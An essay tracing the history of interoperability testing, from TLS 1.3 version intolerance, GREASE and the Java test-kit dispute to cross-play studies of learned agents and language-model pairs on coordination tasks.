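The browser and the server have to agree on a version of TLS before they can encrypt anything. The browser sends the number of the newest version it supports, and the server replies with the newest one that both support. For historical reasons TLS 1.2 has the number 3.3, and TLS 1.3 was to have 3.4. A server that supported only TLS 1.2 should have replied "3.3" and continued, but in many measurements more than 3% of servers disconnected. These servers had a bug that did no harm until a client sent a higher version number than they supported.

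Browser makers had met the same fault when they introduced TLS 1.2. They had worked around it by letting the browser retry with an older version, but an attacker could fake the failure and force the connection onto an obsolete, weaker protocol. The POODLE attack, published in 2014, exploited that weakness. This time the designers accepted a proposal from David Benjamin, an engineer at Google. The browser would put the old version number, 3.3, in the usual place and list the versions it actually supported in an optional field, which older servers would ignore.

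That fixed most of the servers. In February 2017 Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some of their users, and far more connections failed than expected. The cause was often *middleboxes*, devices that companies and mobile operators install to inspect traffic on their networks. Some blocked connections that lacked fields present in every earlier version. The designers then made TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2 to outside observers and ran the trials again.

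| Trial | Connections that succeeded with TLS 1.2 | With TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, early 2017 | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Chrome, early 2017 | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Firefox, after the disguise | 98.42% | 98.37% |
| Chrome, after the disguise | 98.6% | 98.8% |

The early Chrome trial lost six of every hundred connections that TLS 1.2 would have completed. The Firefox and Chrome figures are not directly comparable because the two trials used different websites, but versions can be compared within each trial. After the change, Chrome and Firefox both turned on TLS 1.3 for everyone. According to Cloudflare, TLS 1.3's share of connections to its websites rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to between 5% and 6% some months later.

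A plugfest would probably not have found the middleboxes. Their makers had no reason to attend because they were not trying to implement TLS 1.3, and the browser makers had no list of the devices. A trial with real users could find them because it included whatever equipment those users had. The browser makers could also compare connection failures with those under TLS 1.2 and turn TLS 1.3 off. In *Intent to Implement and Ship*, the Chrome team planned to keep that ability in the final release, partly because some Cisco firewalls were still breaking connections.

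Staged release would suit AI agents as well, but with more care, because an agent may have spent money before anyone notices a mistake.

### Random values that keep products tolerant

The version fault went unnoticed for years because nobody used the part of the protocol that was meant to change. Engineers compare this to a door hinge that rusts from disuse. The IETF published Benjamin's remedy, GREASE, as RFC 8701 (Benjamin, 2020, *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*).

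TLS reserves some meaningless values that no future version will use. A browser picks some at random and adds them to its lists of encryption methods, extensions and versions. A correct server ignores them. A faulty one breaks the connection, so its maker finds the mistake while the product is new and before the fault is widespread (Benjamin, 2019, *Applying GREASE to TLS Extensibility*, an earlier draft). Every connection from such a browser is a small conformance test that nobody has to organise. The same practice in Wi-Fi access points might have exposed the older devices that could not cope with WPA3.

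GREASE misses some faults. Sullivan points out that it targeted servers, and that middleboxes could still become intolerant of change. A product may also accept every unknown value except one. One encryption library, still in use in some printers, had used the number 40 for an experimental extension. When the designers of TLS 1.3 later assigned that number to an essential part of the protocol, the printers failed, even though they could ignore random unknown values.

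Agent protocols could use the same technique with little effort. If the A2A specification required agents to ignore fields they do not recognise, a test host could add a few invented fields to ordinary messages and see which agents stopped working. Developers could also keep sending these fields after release, when no test host is checking for failures.

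## 2006 to 2011: Disputes over reference implementations and control of the tests

When a specification omits something or is unclear, programmers often copy the behaviour of the product theirs connects to. If most of them copy the same product, its behaviour, including its mistakes, becomes the standard in practice, and its owner gains some control over everyone else's products. Two disputes of this kind, one about Java and one about databases in web browsers, ended between 2010 and 2011.

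### One partner for every test

*What's 'interop testing' and why is it so tricky?* (2021), a post from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific Internet address registry, gives the example of a specification that limits a username to 16 bytes but does not explain how to treat spaces before or after it. One programmer may ignore the spaces and another may count them as part of the name, and both have followed the specification. The first publicly visible implementation, especially a free one, then gains what the post calls a "moral force". Its developers tend to assume that anyone who differs from them has to change, although they were as likely as anyone to have misread the specification.

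Some certification schemes deliberately choose such a product as a *golden unit*, a particular device or program that serves as the test partner for every candidate product. ZigBee, a low-power radio standard for devices such as thermostats and smart meters, had four golden units for its 2012 version, from Atmel, Freescale, Silicon Labs and Texas Instruments. A single laboratory tested all four, and Friedrich reports in *Golden Units Are Certified For ZigBee 2012* that they became the devices used to judge all later ZigBee platforms.

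Golden units are appealing mostly because they reduce the number of tests. Testing 20 products against one golden unit takes 20 tests and testing them against four takes 80, whereas testing every pair takes 190. A laboratory can also keep the unit and repeat a test months later without asking a rival vendor to come back.

Tests against a golden unit never connect two candidate products to each other. Suppose the golden unit ignores spaces in usernames. Product P adds spaces before a short name, product Q adds them after it, and each compares names character by character. Both pass, but P and Q reject each other's users. If the golden unit instead wrongly requires spaces before the name, Q's maker has to copy the mistake to get a certificate.

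Using several golden units reduces both risks, which is one advantage of the Wi-Fi Alliance's six-vendor test bed. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the ZigBee group's successor, goes further for its smart-home products. Its *Interop Lab* describes a laboratory and plugfests that test products against all the participating companies' systems.

### Java: Sun's specification, Sun's program and Sun's tests

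A Java program can run on any computer that has the Java platform installed. Sun Microsystems created Java, wrote the reference implementation, and led the Java Community Process (JCP), in which companies and individuals agreed on the specifications. Sun also owned the Java Compatibility Kit, the test suite that an implementation had to pass before its developer could call it compatible.

Vendors ran the kit themselves and told Sun when they had passed, and Sun could audit their results, according to a JCP presentation (2008). Joda's *Shedding new light on No Java SE 7 JSR* (2009) quotes the same rules, under which a product that passed 119,999 of the 120,000 tests was incompatible. Its author, Stephen Colebourne, belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that publishes open-source software, but he relied mainly on the JCP's own minutes. An implementer had to pass to use the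 Java name and, under Sun's licence for the specification, to obtain rights to the patents and other intellectual property involved.

In May 2005 Apache started Harmony, an independent open-source implementation of Java, with IBM as its main corporate sponsor. Sun's executive in charge of Java welcomed it and wrote that Sun had designed its licensing rules to allow such projects. But when Apache asked for the test kit in August 2006, Sun offered a licence with a "field of use" restriction, which limited where people could run the tested software. The Apache Software Foundation gave the example that a user could have run Harmony on an office computer but not inside a kiosk or an X-ray machine. Apache could not accept this, because open-source licences let people use the software for any purpose.

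In *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems*, Magnusson (2007), who led Harmony, gave Sun 30 days to offer Apache better terms or explain publicly why it would not. He argued that Sun was breaking the agreement that every JCP member had signed. One clause barred the company leading a specification from restricting anyone's right to create or distribute an independent implementation. Another required it to license the necessary intellectual property to compatible implementations without royalties. Magnusson said Sun's restrictions protected parts of its commercial Java business.

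Sun did not answer the contract argument in public. Simon Phipps, its head of open source, wrote that the matter was too complex for "press soundbites or one-sided open letters", according to Eclipse's *A Response from Sun* (2007). That August, Sun offered a free licence for the kit, but only for software that derived substantially from OpenJDK, the open-source release of Sun's own Java code. OpenJDK's *Governance Board Minutes* (2007) record that most board members wanted Sun to make the kit available to any implementation, though they generally praised the licence as a step forward.

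The JCP's executive committees mostly sided with Apache. In a February 2007 straw poll, 17 members agreed that such restrictions broke the agreement, two disagreed and three abstained. That December, the committee for desktop and server Java voted ten to none, with four abstentions, to ask Sun to drop them. Neither vote was binding, and by June 2008 talks between Sun and Apache had failed.

Oracle was among the ten, and it also proposed turning the JCP into an independent, vendor-neutral standards body. But after Oracle bought Sun in 2010, it kept the restriction. In December 2010 the committee approved the next two versions of Java on Oracle's terms by 12 votes to 3, as eWeek's *JCP Gives Java 7, 8 Roadmaps Greenlight Under Protest* reported. Apache, Google and an individual member, Tim Peierls, voted against. Apache then left the JCP, and its statement, *The ASF Resigns From the JCP Executive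 Committee*, concluded that Java specifications were "proprietary technology" available only on the owner's terms.

### What the missing test kit cost Harmony

In December 2008 Harmony reported that it had finished more than 99% of the programming interfaces that Java SE 5 required and was ready to run the kit, according to Apache Software Foundation board minutes. It might still have needed a lot of work to pass, because a finished interface can behave wrongly. One user commenting on Colebourne's post found that nearly all of the graphical programs he tried failed on Harmony.

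The project never found out. It published regular test builds but saw little point in an official release that companies would not risk using. The risk seemed greater after Oracle sued Google in August 2010 over Android, which used parts of Harmony's code. In October IBM moved its open-source Java work to OpenJDK. About half of Harmony's managers and recently active programmers worked for IBM, and within months development had almost stopped. Apache closed the project on 16 November 2011.

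The project blamed both the missing licence and the loss of its sponsored programmers. InfoQ's *Apache Harmony Finale* (2011) adds that Harmony's engine for running programs had fallen behind Sun's in speed and that few people used it outside demonstrations. Passing the tests might therefore not have made Harmony popular, but without the test kit it could not compete as a certified product.

Harmony's work still reached many people. Android used its libraries, and Sun adopted Harmony's faster version of a common data structure, which improved one benchmark by 3% to 5%. Colebourne took this as evidence that competing implementations benefit even people who never use them.

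Independent implementations also improved the tests. When Sun's commercial partners first wrote their own versions of the software that runs Java programs, they found tests that relied on assumptions true only of Sun's version. Sun changed those tests, and its rules let licensees challenge any test that was biased towards one implementation. Harmony had no licence, so it could neither run the tests nor challenge them.

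Programmers disagreed about how much bias remained. In a 2009 exchange, Andrew Hughes argued that the kit really checked compatibility with Sun's program, because it followed Sun's reading of unclear points in the specification. He also thought that only software derived from Sun's code had ever passed. Haley, who worked at Red Hat, doubted that, because IBM had written an implementation without Sun's code.

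Oracle has continued to distinguish between derived and independent implementations. OpenJDK's *Gaining Access to the JCK* offers the kit free to developers whose implementations derive from OpenJDK. Inside Java (2018) points to commercial terms for independent implementations and says these terms help pay for development.

### Web SQL: three browsers and one database

The second dispute was over Web SQL Database, a draft standard that let a web page store data in the browser and search it with SQL, the usual language for databases. By 2010 Chrome, Safari and Opera supported it, and all three used SQLite, a free database program that anyone could copy. The draft did not define its own version of SQL. According to Barstow (2010), who chaired the W3C group responsible for the draft, it referred readers to SQLite instead.

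*Beyond HTML5*, which Mozilla published in June 2010 to explain its objections, argues that SQLite is a finished product, not a specification, and that its manual is the best description of the SQL it accepts. If web pages came to depend on SQLite's exact behaviour, a new release could break them. Mozilla had already seen this happen with Firefox extensions, which could use SQLite directly.

Lawson's *Web SQL Database* (2014) describes how much of SQLite was exposed to web pages, including its internal table of contents and its unusual rules for data types. A browser maker using a different database would have had to imitate all of that.

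The W3C needed several independent implementations before the *Web SQL Database* draft could advance, but "all interested implementors have used the same SQL backend" (Hickson, 2010). The group therefore published the draft as a note on 18 November 2010 and stopped work on it. Browser makers turned to IndexedDB, a lower-level way of storing data that Mozilla and Microsoft preferred. Firefox could still use SQLite underneath, but web pages would not access it directly, so Mozilla could upgrade or replace SQLite without breaking them.

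Many developers thought this was a mistake. Maynard (2011) complained to the W3C's mailing list that Web SQL had died because SQLite was "too good". One of Mozilla's readers argued that modern operating systems had all taken their TCP/IP code from the same version of Unix, and that nobody had proposed abandoning TCP/IP over this. The comparison is weak, because tests of six separate TCP programs had already revealed ambiguities in that specification in 1979, and Web SQL was never tested in this way with a second database.

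The developers had a better argument about usability. Lawson had worked with both Web SQL and IndexedDB and still preferred Web SQL in 2014, by which time every major browser except Safari had shipped IndexedDB. Chrome has since removed Web SQL, as Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL* explains. Waiting for independent implementations protected the web from SQLite's quirks, but developers lost a working tool that many of them found easier.

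### The case for a reference implementation

A reference implementation can settle an argument in minutes, but the engineers who tested the first GSM phones had none. Apache Harmony's draft guidelines told programmers to follow the specification first and to copy the behavior of Sun's reference implementation wherever the text was silent or plainly illogical. Harmony's programmers also wrote tests that deliberately caused errors so that they could match the way Sun's program reported them.

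A reusable reference implementation also makes it easier to enter the market. The OpenJDK board heard that certifying a product built almost entirely from Sun's code took little effort. A vendor that had written major parts itself could need weeks or months to fix the bugs that the tests found, often in error handling.

Owners may also fear that loose control will split a standard. In *Quick Thoughts on Oracle/Apache and the Java TCK*, the developer headius (2010) thought Oracle might have a point, because Apache's licence would let anyone distribute altered versions of Harmony without publishing the code. He also considered OpenJDK more mature than Harmony. But requiring implementations to pass the tests before using the Java name would have dealt with most of the concern about altered versions, without Sun restricting the machines on which a compatible version could run.

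### How a tolerated mistake becomes permanent

A product can become the standard even if nobody has chosen it as a reference. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, trace one cause to the old Internet advice that programs should be strict in what they send and tolerant in what they accept. The advice appeared in the 1980 IP specification, with a warning that people might interpret it differently.

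Tolerating faulty messages gets a new protocol working sooner, but the problems build up. When one product sends a faulty message, others accept it because their users want the connection to work. The faulty product's maker sees no failure and has no reason to fix it. Once the product is widespread, every new product has to tolerate the fault too, which engineers call being "bug-for-bug compatible".

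In the encryption protocol TLS, for example, a browser's opening message can carry optional fields in any order, and some may be empty. Some widely used servers disconnected if the last field was empty, so browsers had to put a non-empty field last, although the specification contained no such rule.

Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable outcomes. If most existing products reject faulty messages, developers of a new product notice their mistakes at once and fix them. If most accept faulty messages, new products have to accept them too. In both cases the products already in use act as a conformance test that can override the written one. Only a few companies have the resources to test widely enough to discover all the unwritten rules.

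Thomson and Schinazi recommend that programmers report faults and unclear text, that standards groups keep updating specifications, and that software reject invalid messages with a clear error. Rejecting messages is hard for one company to do alone, because its customers will blame it for the broken connection. At the July 2026 health Connectathon, one vendor relaxed its checks within a day to get other vendors' requests through. Thomson and Schinazi accept that strictness works only if enough products adopt it, and that their advice does not suit devices that can't be updated. The Internet Architecture Board, which published the document, approved it broadly but not unanimously.

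### If everyone tests against the same model

Developers of AI agents will probably test first against the agents their customers are most likely to meet. If most of those run on one company's model, that model could become an unofficial golden unit, and its behavior could become the standard. This is an inference from the cases above.

If the most widely used model treated "book travel" as permission to pay, other developers would adjust their agents to work well with it. A new agent that reserved the seat and asked before paying would then look faulty, although the A2A protocol does not specify which behavior is correct. Official libraries for agent protocols could also spread one reading of the message formats, but a model's habit is harder to notice because it does not appear in any code or document.

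Language models may also be more tolerant than older software, since they can often guess what a badly written request means. Thomson and Schinazi warn against that kind of guessing between programs. If an agent always guesses correctly what one popular partner means, that partner's developer has no reason to write clearer requests, and a third agent may guess differently.

The model's owner would also have some of Sun's power. It could refuse competitors access for testing, or change the unofficial standard by releasing a new version, much as Mozilla feared that a new version of SQLite would break web pages.

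A neutral host could test for this problem by pairing less common agents with each other as well as with the popular one. If two agents, like products P and Q, both work with the popular model but fail with each other, they may have adapted to its behavior instead of to the protocol.

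## 2010 to 2026: Learned agents tested with partners they have not met

Engineers programmed the behaviour of every product in the earlier sections, so they could usually trace a failure to a program or specification and correct it. A learned agent gets most of its behaviour from practice or data, so two of them can fail to work together even when nobody has misread a specification. Researchers were studying this problem in games and simulations long before companies had agents that exchanged work.

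### Joining a team of strangers

In 2010 Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged other researchers to build an agent that could work with teammates it had never met. They called this ad hoc teamwork. Their examples included rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake from different parts of the world, and an online trading agent that has to cooperate with older agents that can no longer be changed. Until then, a single group had usually developed a whole team and tuned its members to each other.

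They also proposed a way to compare two newcomers, A and B. The tester picks a task, draws a random team from a pool of existing agents, and checks that the team can do the task to a minimum standard. The tester then replaces one member, chosen at random, with A, records the team's score, and repeats the task with B in A's place. After many rounds with different teams and tasks, the newcomer with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate.

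This also helps to show who is responsible for a poor result, which ordinary interoperability tests do badly. If a team scores 18 with newcomer A and 12 with newcomer B, the difference is due to the newcomers, apart from luck, because the task and the other members were the same.

Stone and colleagues suggested trying this with "pick-up games" at RoboCup, a yearly robot soccer competition. Robots from several research groups would play on the same team without their programmers coordinating beforehand. The robots would have to adjust during play, whereas engineers at a bake-off rewrote their programs until they worked together.

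### Private conventions in a card game

Many game-playing agents learned through self-play, in which an agent practises against or alongside copies of itself and gradually learns to repeat what earns a reward. This produced very strong players of chess and Go. In a cooperative game, however, the copies can settle on arbitrary habits that other players don't understand.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explained the problem with a simple game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1.0 and one is worth 0.9. Two copies of an agent that practise together (self-play) will settle on one of the nine and score 1.0 every time. A stranger can't know which one they chose, and two strangers who pick among the nine at random average only about 0.11. If both strangers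 reason this way, they choose the 0.9 lever and score 0.9, but ordinary self-play would never lead an agent to choose it.

*Zero-shot coordination* is the general problem in which separately trained agents meet once and must cooperate without time to practise or adapt. Their developers may agree in advance on a training method, but not on what the agents will do in a particular game.

To measure this, researchers fill in a *cross-play matrix*. Each row is the agent that starts, each column is its partner, and each cell holds the pair's average score. The diagonal contains self-play, where an agent meets its usual partner, and every other cell contains *cross-play*. If J(i, j) is the score when agent i starts and agent j is its partner, then for N agents:

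self-play average = (1/N) × the sum of J(i, i)

cross-play average = 1/(N(N−1)) × the sum of J(i, j) for all i ≠ j

A large gap between the two averages means that the agents depend on habits their partners don't share. The layout matches the grid of QUIC clients and servers, but each cell holds a score instead of a pass or fail.

Hu and colleagues filled in such matrices for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about colours and numbers, and a perfect game earns 25 points. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design and random starting point, and every pairing played 10,000 games.

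| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, a leading self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The 12 agents in the top row all came from the same method. Each was close to perfect with its own partner, but they scored almost nothing when paired with each other. In one pair, one agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other took it to mean "play your second card". A developer who tested an agent only with copies of itself would have had no reason to suspect a problem, just as every TCP program in January 1979 could connect to itself.

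*Other-Play*, the method Hu and colleagues proposed, changes the practice partner by shuffling Hanabi's five interchangeable colours differently for each player during training. A habit tied to one colour stops working, so the agents have to rely on signals that still work after the shuffling. Some private habits remained because they didn't depend on which colour was named. One agent, for example, used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

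Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The sample is small, but the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons and tied in two.

Later methods closed more of the gap. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play for Other-Play agents, against 20.52 and 20.41 for its own method. The new agents scored about three and a half points lower than Other-Play agents in self-play, but their score barely fell when they played with unfamiliar partners trained by the same method. They scored only 13.10 in teams with Clone Bot, an agent made by a different method. Sharing a training method helped only with partners that had also used it, and competing AI companies keep much of their training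 secret.

Nearly all of this research also uses a shortcut, which is to run one group's program several times from different random starting points. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, point out that the proper test would have several independent groups build agents from the same written method, but that takes too many resources. They checked the shortcut by varying the programming details of Other-Play agents for another cooperative game, Yokai. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together, against 4.89 for agents from the same version, so the details made no measurable difference.

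This is reassuring about programming details, but one team wrote all the versions, so the experiment says little about ambiguities in a written method.

### Partners that nobody trains with

A learned agent can also adapt too closely to its test partners if its developer can train it with them. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) kept the test partners out of training, as image-recognition researchers do with test pictures.

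Melting Pot is a collection of simulated worlds for 2 to 16 players. In one, players earn points by picking berries, but the berries stop growing unless somebody spends time cleaning the river. Developers may train agents in that world as much as they like. For the test, the organisers add players they trained separately and never released for practice. Each combination of a world and a set of unfamiliar players is a *scenario*, and the first version had more than 80.

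Leibo and colleagues use the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. Its cars may be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars, or they may become the majority. Melting Pot therefore tests new agents both as "visitors", when a few of them join a larger group of strangers, and as "residents", when a few strangers join a larger group of them. It also fills a world entirely with copies of one agent to see what happens when everybody behaves the same way.

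Agents trained to maximise the group's reward often did worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own, perhaps because they had learned to count on everyone else cooperating. For AI agents, this would mean that a developer could make its own agents work well together but leave them less prepared to work with another company's agents.

The organisers can also measure how well the unfamiliar players do, since a new agent might score well at their expense. A neutral host could do the same for agents from different companies, and could keep some test partners secret. Keeping them secret would be harder than in Melting Pot, because the most important partners are commercial agents that any developer can buy and practise with.

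### Half a maze each

Language models can discuss what a signal means, which the Hanabi agents could not, and this seems to prevent the worst collapses. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), all-Grok 3 Mini teams averaged 14.9 points at Hanabi and all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored between the two. This evidence is preliminary and covers only one pair of models. The scores are far below the 24 points that trained agents reach with their own partners, so these models had fewer private conventions that a new partner would not share.

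The most detailed study of language models as partners is *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave two agents the same 6×6 maze but hid about half the cells on each agent's map, so the agents could see the whole maze only by combining their maps. A move counted only if both agents agreed on it. The researchers set no message format, apart from a phrase to announce that the agents had finished, because they doubted that any fixed protocol could cover every real situation.

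A conversation could last up to 50 turns. Another model, GPT-4.1, then read it and extracted the agreed route. A program checked the route against the maze and tried many coordinate systems, so that an unusual notation would not count as a mistake. The main score gives credit for partial progress:

score = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest path has eight steps and the agents stop two steps short of the goal, they score (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. Agents that finish further from the goal than they started get a negative score.

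Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models from ten developers. Each model tried to solve mazes alone with the full map, alone with two half-hidden maps, and with a copy of itself, each holding one of the half-hidden maps. They then tested mixed pairs of models from five of the developers. Most models could solve at least part of a maze alone, and about half were nearly perfect with the full map. About a third did noticeably worse when they had to combine the two maps alone, and nearly all did worse when they worked with a copy.

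The size of the drop varied a lot. Pairs of GPT-5 scored 0.99, and their few failures came from the program that read the route. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48, and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39. Smaller models trained on a larger model's output lost the most.

In one failed conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first wrote each position as row then column, without saying so, and the second read it as column then row. They did not notice the mismatch because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), mean the same in either order. But when the first described the cell at (1,2), the second looked at the cell at (2,1). Every message was well formed, as the Mars orbiter's file was, but here both sides were the same model.

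### When the partner comes from another developer

Speaking order had a clear effect. When OpenAI's o3 started a conversation with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 and reached the goal in 52% of mazes. When GPT-4.1 mini started, they scored 0.62 and reached the goal in 31%. o3 typically opened by defining its coordinates, describing what it could see and asking for the missing cells. GPT-4.1 mini did none of this reliably, and when it went first, o3 tended to copy its looser style.

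Davidson and colleagues had o3 send one opening message, then replaced it with a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini. The results were much better than two copies of GPT-4.1 mini usually achieve. Bringing in o3 late in a conversation helped less, because the confusion had already built up.

The published scores include pairs from different companies:

| Models A and B | Two copies of A | Two copies of B | A starts with B | B starts with A |
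|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini (both OpenAI) | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Grok 3 Mini (xAI) and GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) and GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Only the bottom pair scored lower together than either model did with a copy of itself, and those differences are within or close to the margin of error. Davidson and colleagues also ran every pairing of four everyday models from different developers: Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. In the resulting matrix, the 12 cells that pair different models average 0.74 and the four that pair a model with its own copy average 0.67, so these models did slightly better with competitors' models than with copies of themselves.

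Part of that comes from Claude Sonnet 4. Its copies sometimes split up to explore the maze separately, which the grading program could not track. Without that model, the averages are 0.75 for mixed pairs and 0.74 for copies. In Hanabi, the agents' self-play scores were almost ten times their cross-play scores, but in these mazes that gap disappeared.

In a statistical analysis of 53 pairings, the odds of any disagreement were about 40% lower between copies of one model than between different models. But a disagreement does not always mean failure. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move, and Grok 3 Mini compared their maps until the two agreed on the right one.

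The researchers did not need the developers to take part, because they used the models through the same interfaces as any customer. They published the scores by name. This avoids the secrecy of a plugfest, but it works only for products already on sale, and the best time to fix a product is before its release.

### What it costs to split a problem

A single kind of puzzle might have given misleading results. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 32 tasks in three families: finding paths on maps, answering questions about networks and family trees, and solving constraint puzzles such as timetables. A model working alone could do nearly all of the tasks well. The researchers tested 11 models from seven providers, running each task 50 times in each condition.

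They defined the cost of working together as

tax = score alone with the whole problem − score of two copies with half the information each

On the constraint puzzles, for example, the models averaged 0.867 alone and 0.738 in pairs, a drop of 0.129, or about 15%.

| Type of task | Alone, whole problem | Alone, both halves | Two copies, one half each | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps and paths | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
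| Networks and relationships | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraint puzzles | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

The third column makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between one agent and two. A single agent that received both halves separately had to fit them together, just as a pair must, and its performance dropped very little. Between 80% and 86% of the total drop appeared only when the halves went to separate agents, so the difficulty was mostly in the conversation.

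Sun and colleagues read the failed conversations and found four common faults:

- *Grounding.* An agent stated something that neither agent's information supported. On a street map, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed walls with the rows and columns swapped, and its partner corrected other coordinates but left the false walls in the route.
- *Querying.* The agents did not ask for what they lacked. Two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle, never asked a specific question, and got one of 12 answers right.
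- *Integration.* They never wrote down the combined picture. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first step of a maze and declared it finished.
- *Re-derivation.* One agent accepted an answer without working through it again. In another maze, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked a cell as a wall, sent its partner a route through that cell in the same message, and ended the task before the partner could check.

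About two thirds of the failed runs had at least two of these faults. A language model labelled the faults. Four experts relabelled 100 of the conversations, and their majority labels had moderate or substantial agreement with the model's on each fault.

The researchers then added four rules to the agents' instructions. Each agent had to give the source of every claim, ask a specific question in its second message, and write out the combined facts before proposing an answer. Neither could finish until the other had recalculated the result. These rules recovered about 38% of the tax, plus or minus 14 points, without retraining any model. Conversations fell from an average of 18.2 turns to 15.9, although individual messages grew longer.

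Sun and colleagues tried only three mixed pairs because testing every pair would have cost too much. Each combined a weak model, GPT-4.1 nano, with a much stronger one. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.352, but the mixed pairs scored between 0.71 and 0.76, closer to the scores of their stronger models. The pair with GPT-5, which comes from the same company as GPT-4.1 nano, scored about the same as the two pairs with other companies' models, but one same-company pair is too few to rule out a difference. In this study, GPT-5's pair did slightly better when GPT-4.1 nano went first (0.756 against 0.706), so a strong opening does not help on every task.

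Most of the loss in these two studies thus appears before a second developer is involved. A company can find a large part of it by splitting problems between two copies of its own agent, without a competitor or a neutral host. A host that recorded only mixed pairs could mistake a weak partner for incompatibility. It would also need the results for each agent paired with its own copy (the diagonal of the matrix), and would count only the difference between mixed and same-agent results as a fault of the combination.

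The models in both studies are now old. In November 2025 GPT-5 already lost almost nothing in the 6×6 mazes, and Sun and colleagues found that the loss from working together shrank as models became more capable. Two of the strongest models they tested did slightly better in pairs than alone on constraint puzzles. This fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will decline as AI systems communicate better.

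### One light bulb with two meanings

A newer experiment gives less reason to expect that. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026) tested language models on a small game in which they cannot talk freely. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also quit and take a point or less.

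The light works perfectly as long as both players agree whether "on" means cat or dog. Strangers have no such agreement, and if a partner is equally likely to use either meaning, signalling earns ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 points on average, while removing the wall always earns 10 − 5 = 5.

Agents built on different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that the choice of meaning was arbitrary but still chose "on" for cat as the more usual reading. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on" for dog as the natural convention and guessed wrong. Gemini 3 Pro used its meaning consistently, so it did well with copies of itself, and only a test with another company's model would have revealed the fault to its developer.

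The result resembles the first bake-off's checksums, but each model's habit came from its training, and no text defines what the light means. The habits also changed easily. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told in its instructions that its partner was an identical copy. The rest of the time with that instruction, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it.

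More capable models were not reliably better. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe option, but the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Real agents can usually ask each other questions, so the game exaggerates how often they would clash. But it isolates the case where an agent doesn't ask because its own reading seems obvious. In the mazes, the agents could recover from a misunderstanding over 50 turns. An agent that acts on a single message, such as an order or a payment, may not get that chance. A host looking for incompatibilities between developers' agents would therefore learn more from short tasks with ambiguous signals than from long conversations.

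Hayler and colleagues also tested a remedy they call a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text of general principles for working with unfamiliar partners. Every agent receives the same text. With it, the agents in the light game consistently removed the wall and collected their 5 points. A program could also search for good principles, and in some games the ones it found did better than the handwritten ones.

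Companies could adopt such a text more easily than a shared training method, since they only have to add it to an agent's instructions. But like the specifications in earlier sections, it helps only when both sides follow it. A host could run each pair of agents with and without the text to learn which failures come from a missing agreement and which remain after the agents have one.

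## 2024 to 2026: Test suites and the first interoperability events for agent protocols

Agents from different companies must be able to exchange messages before they can understand each other. The two main agent protocols, MCP and A2A, now both have test suites for this exchange, and identity and security specialists have organised an event to connect different vendors' MCP products.

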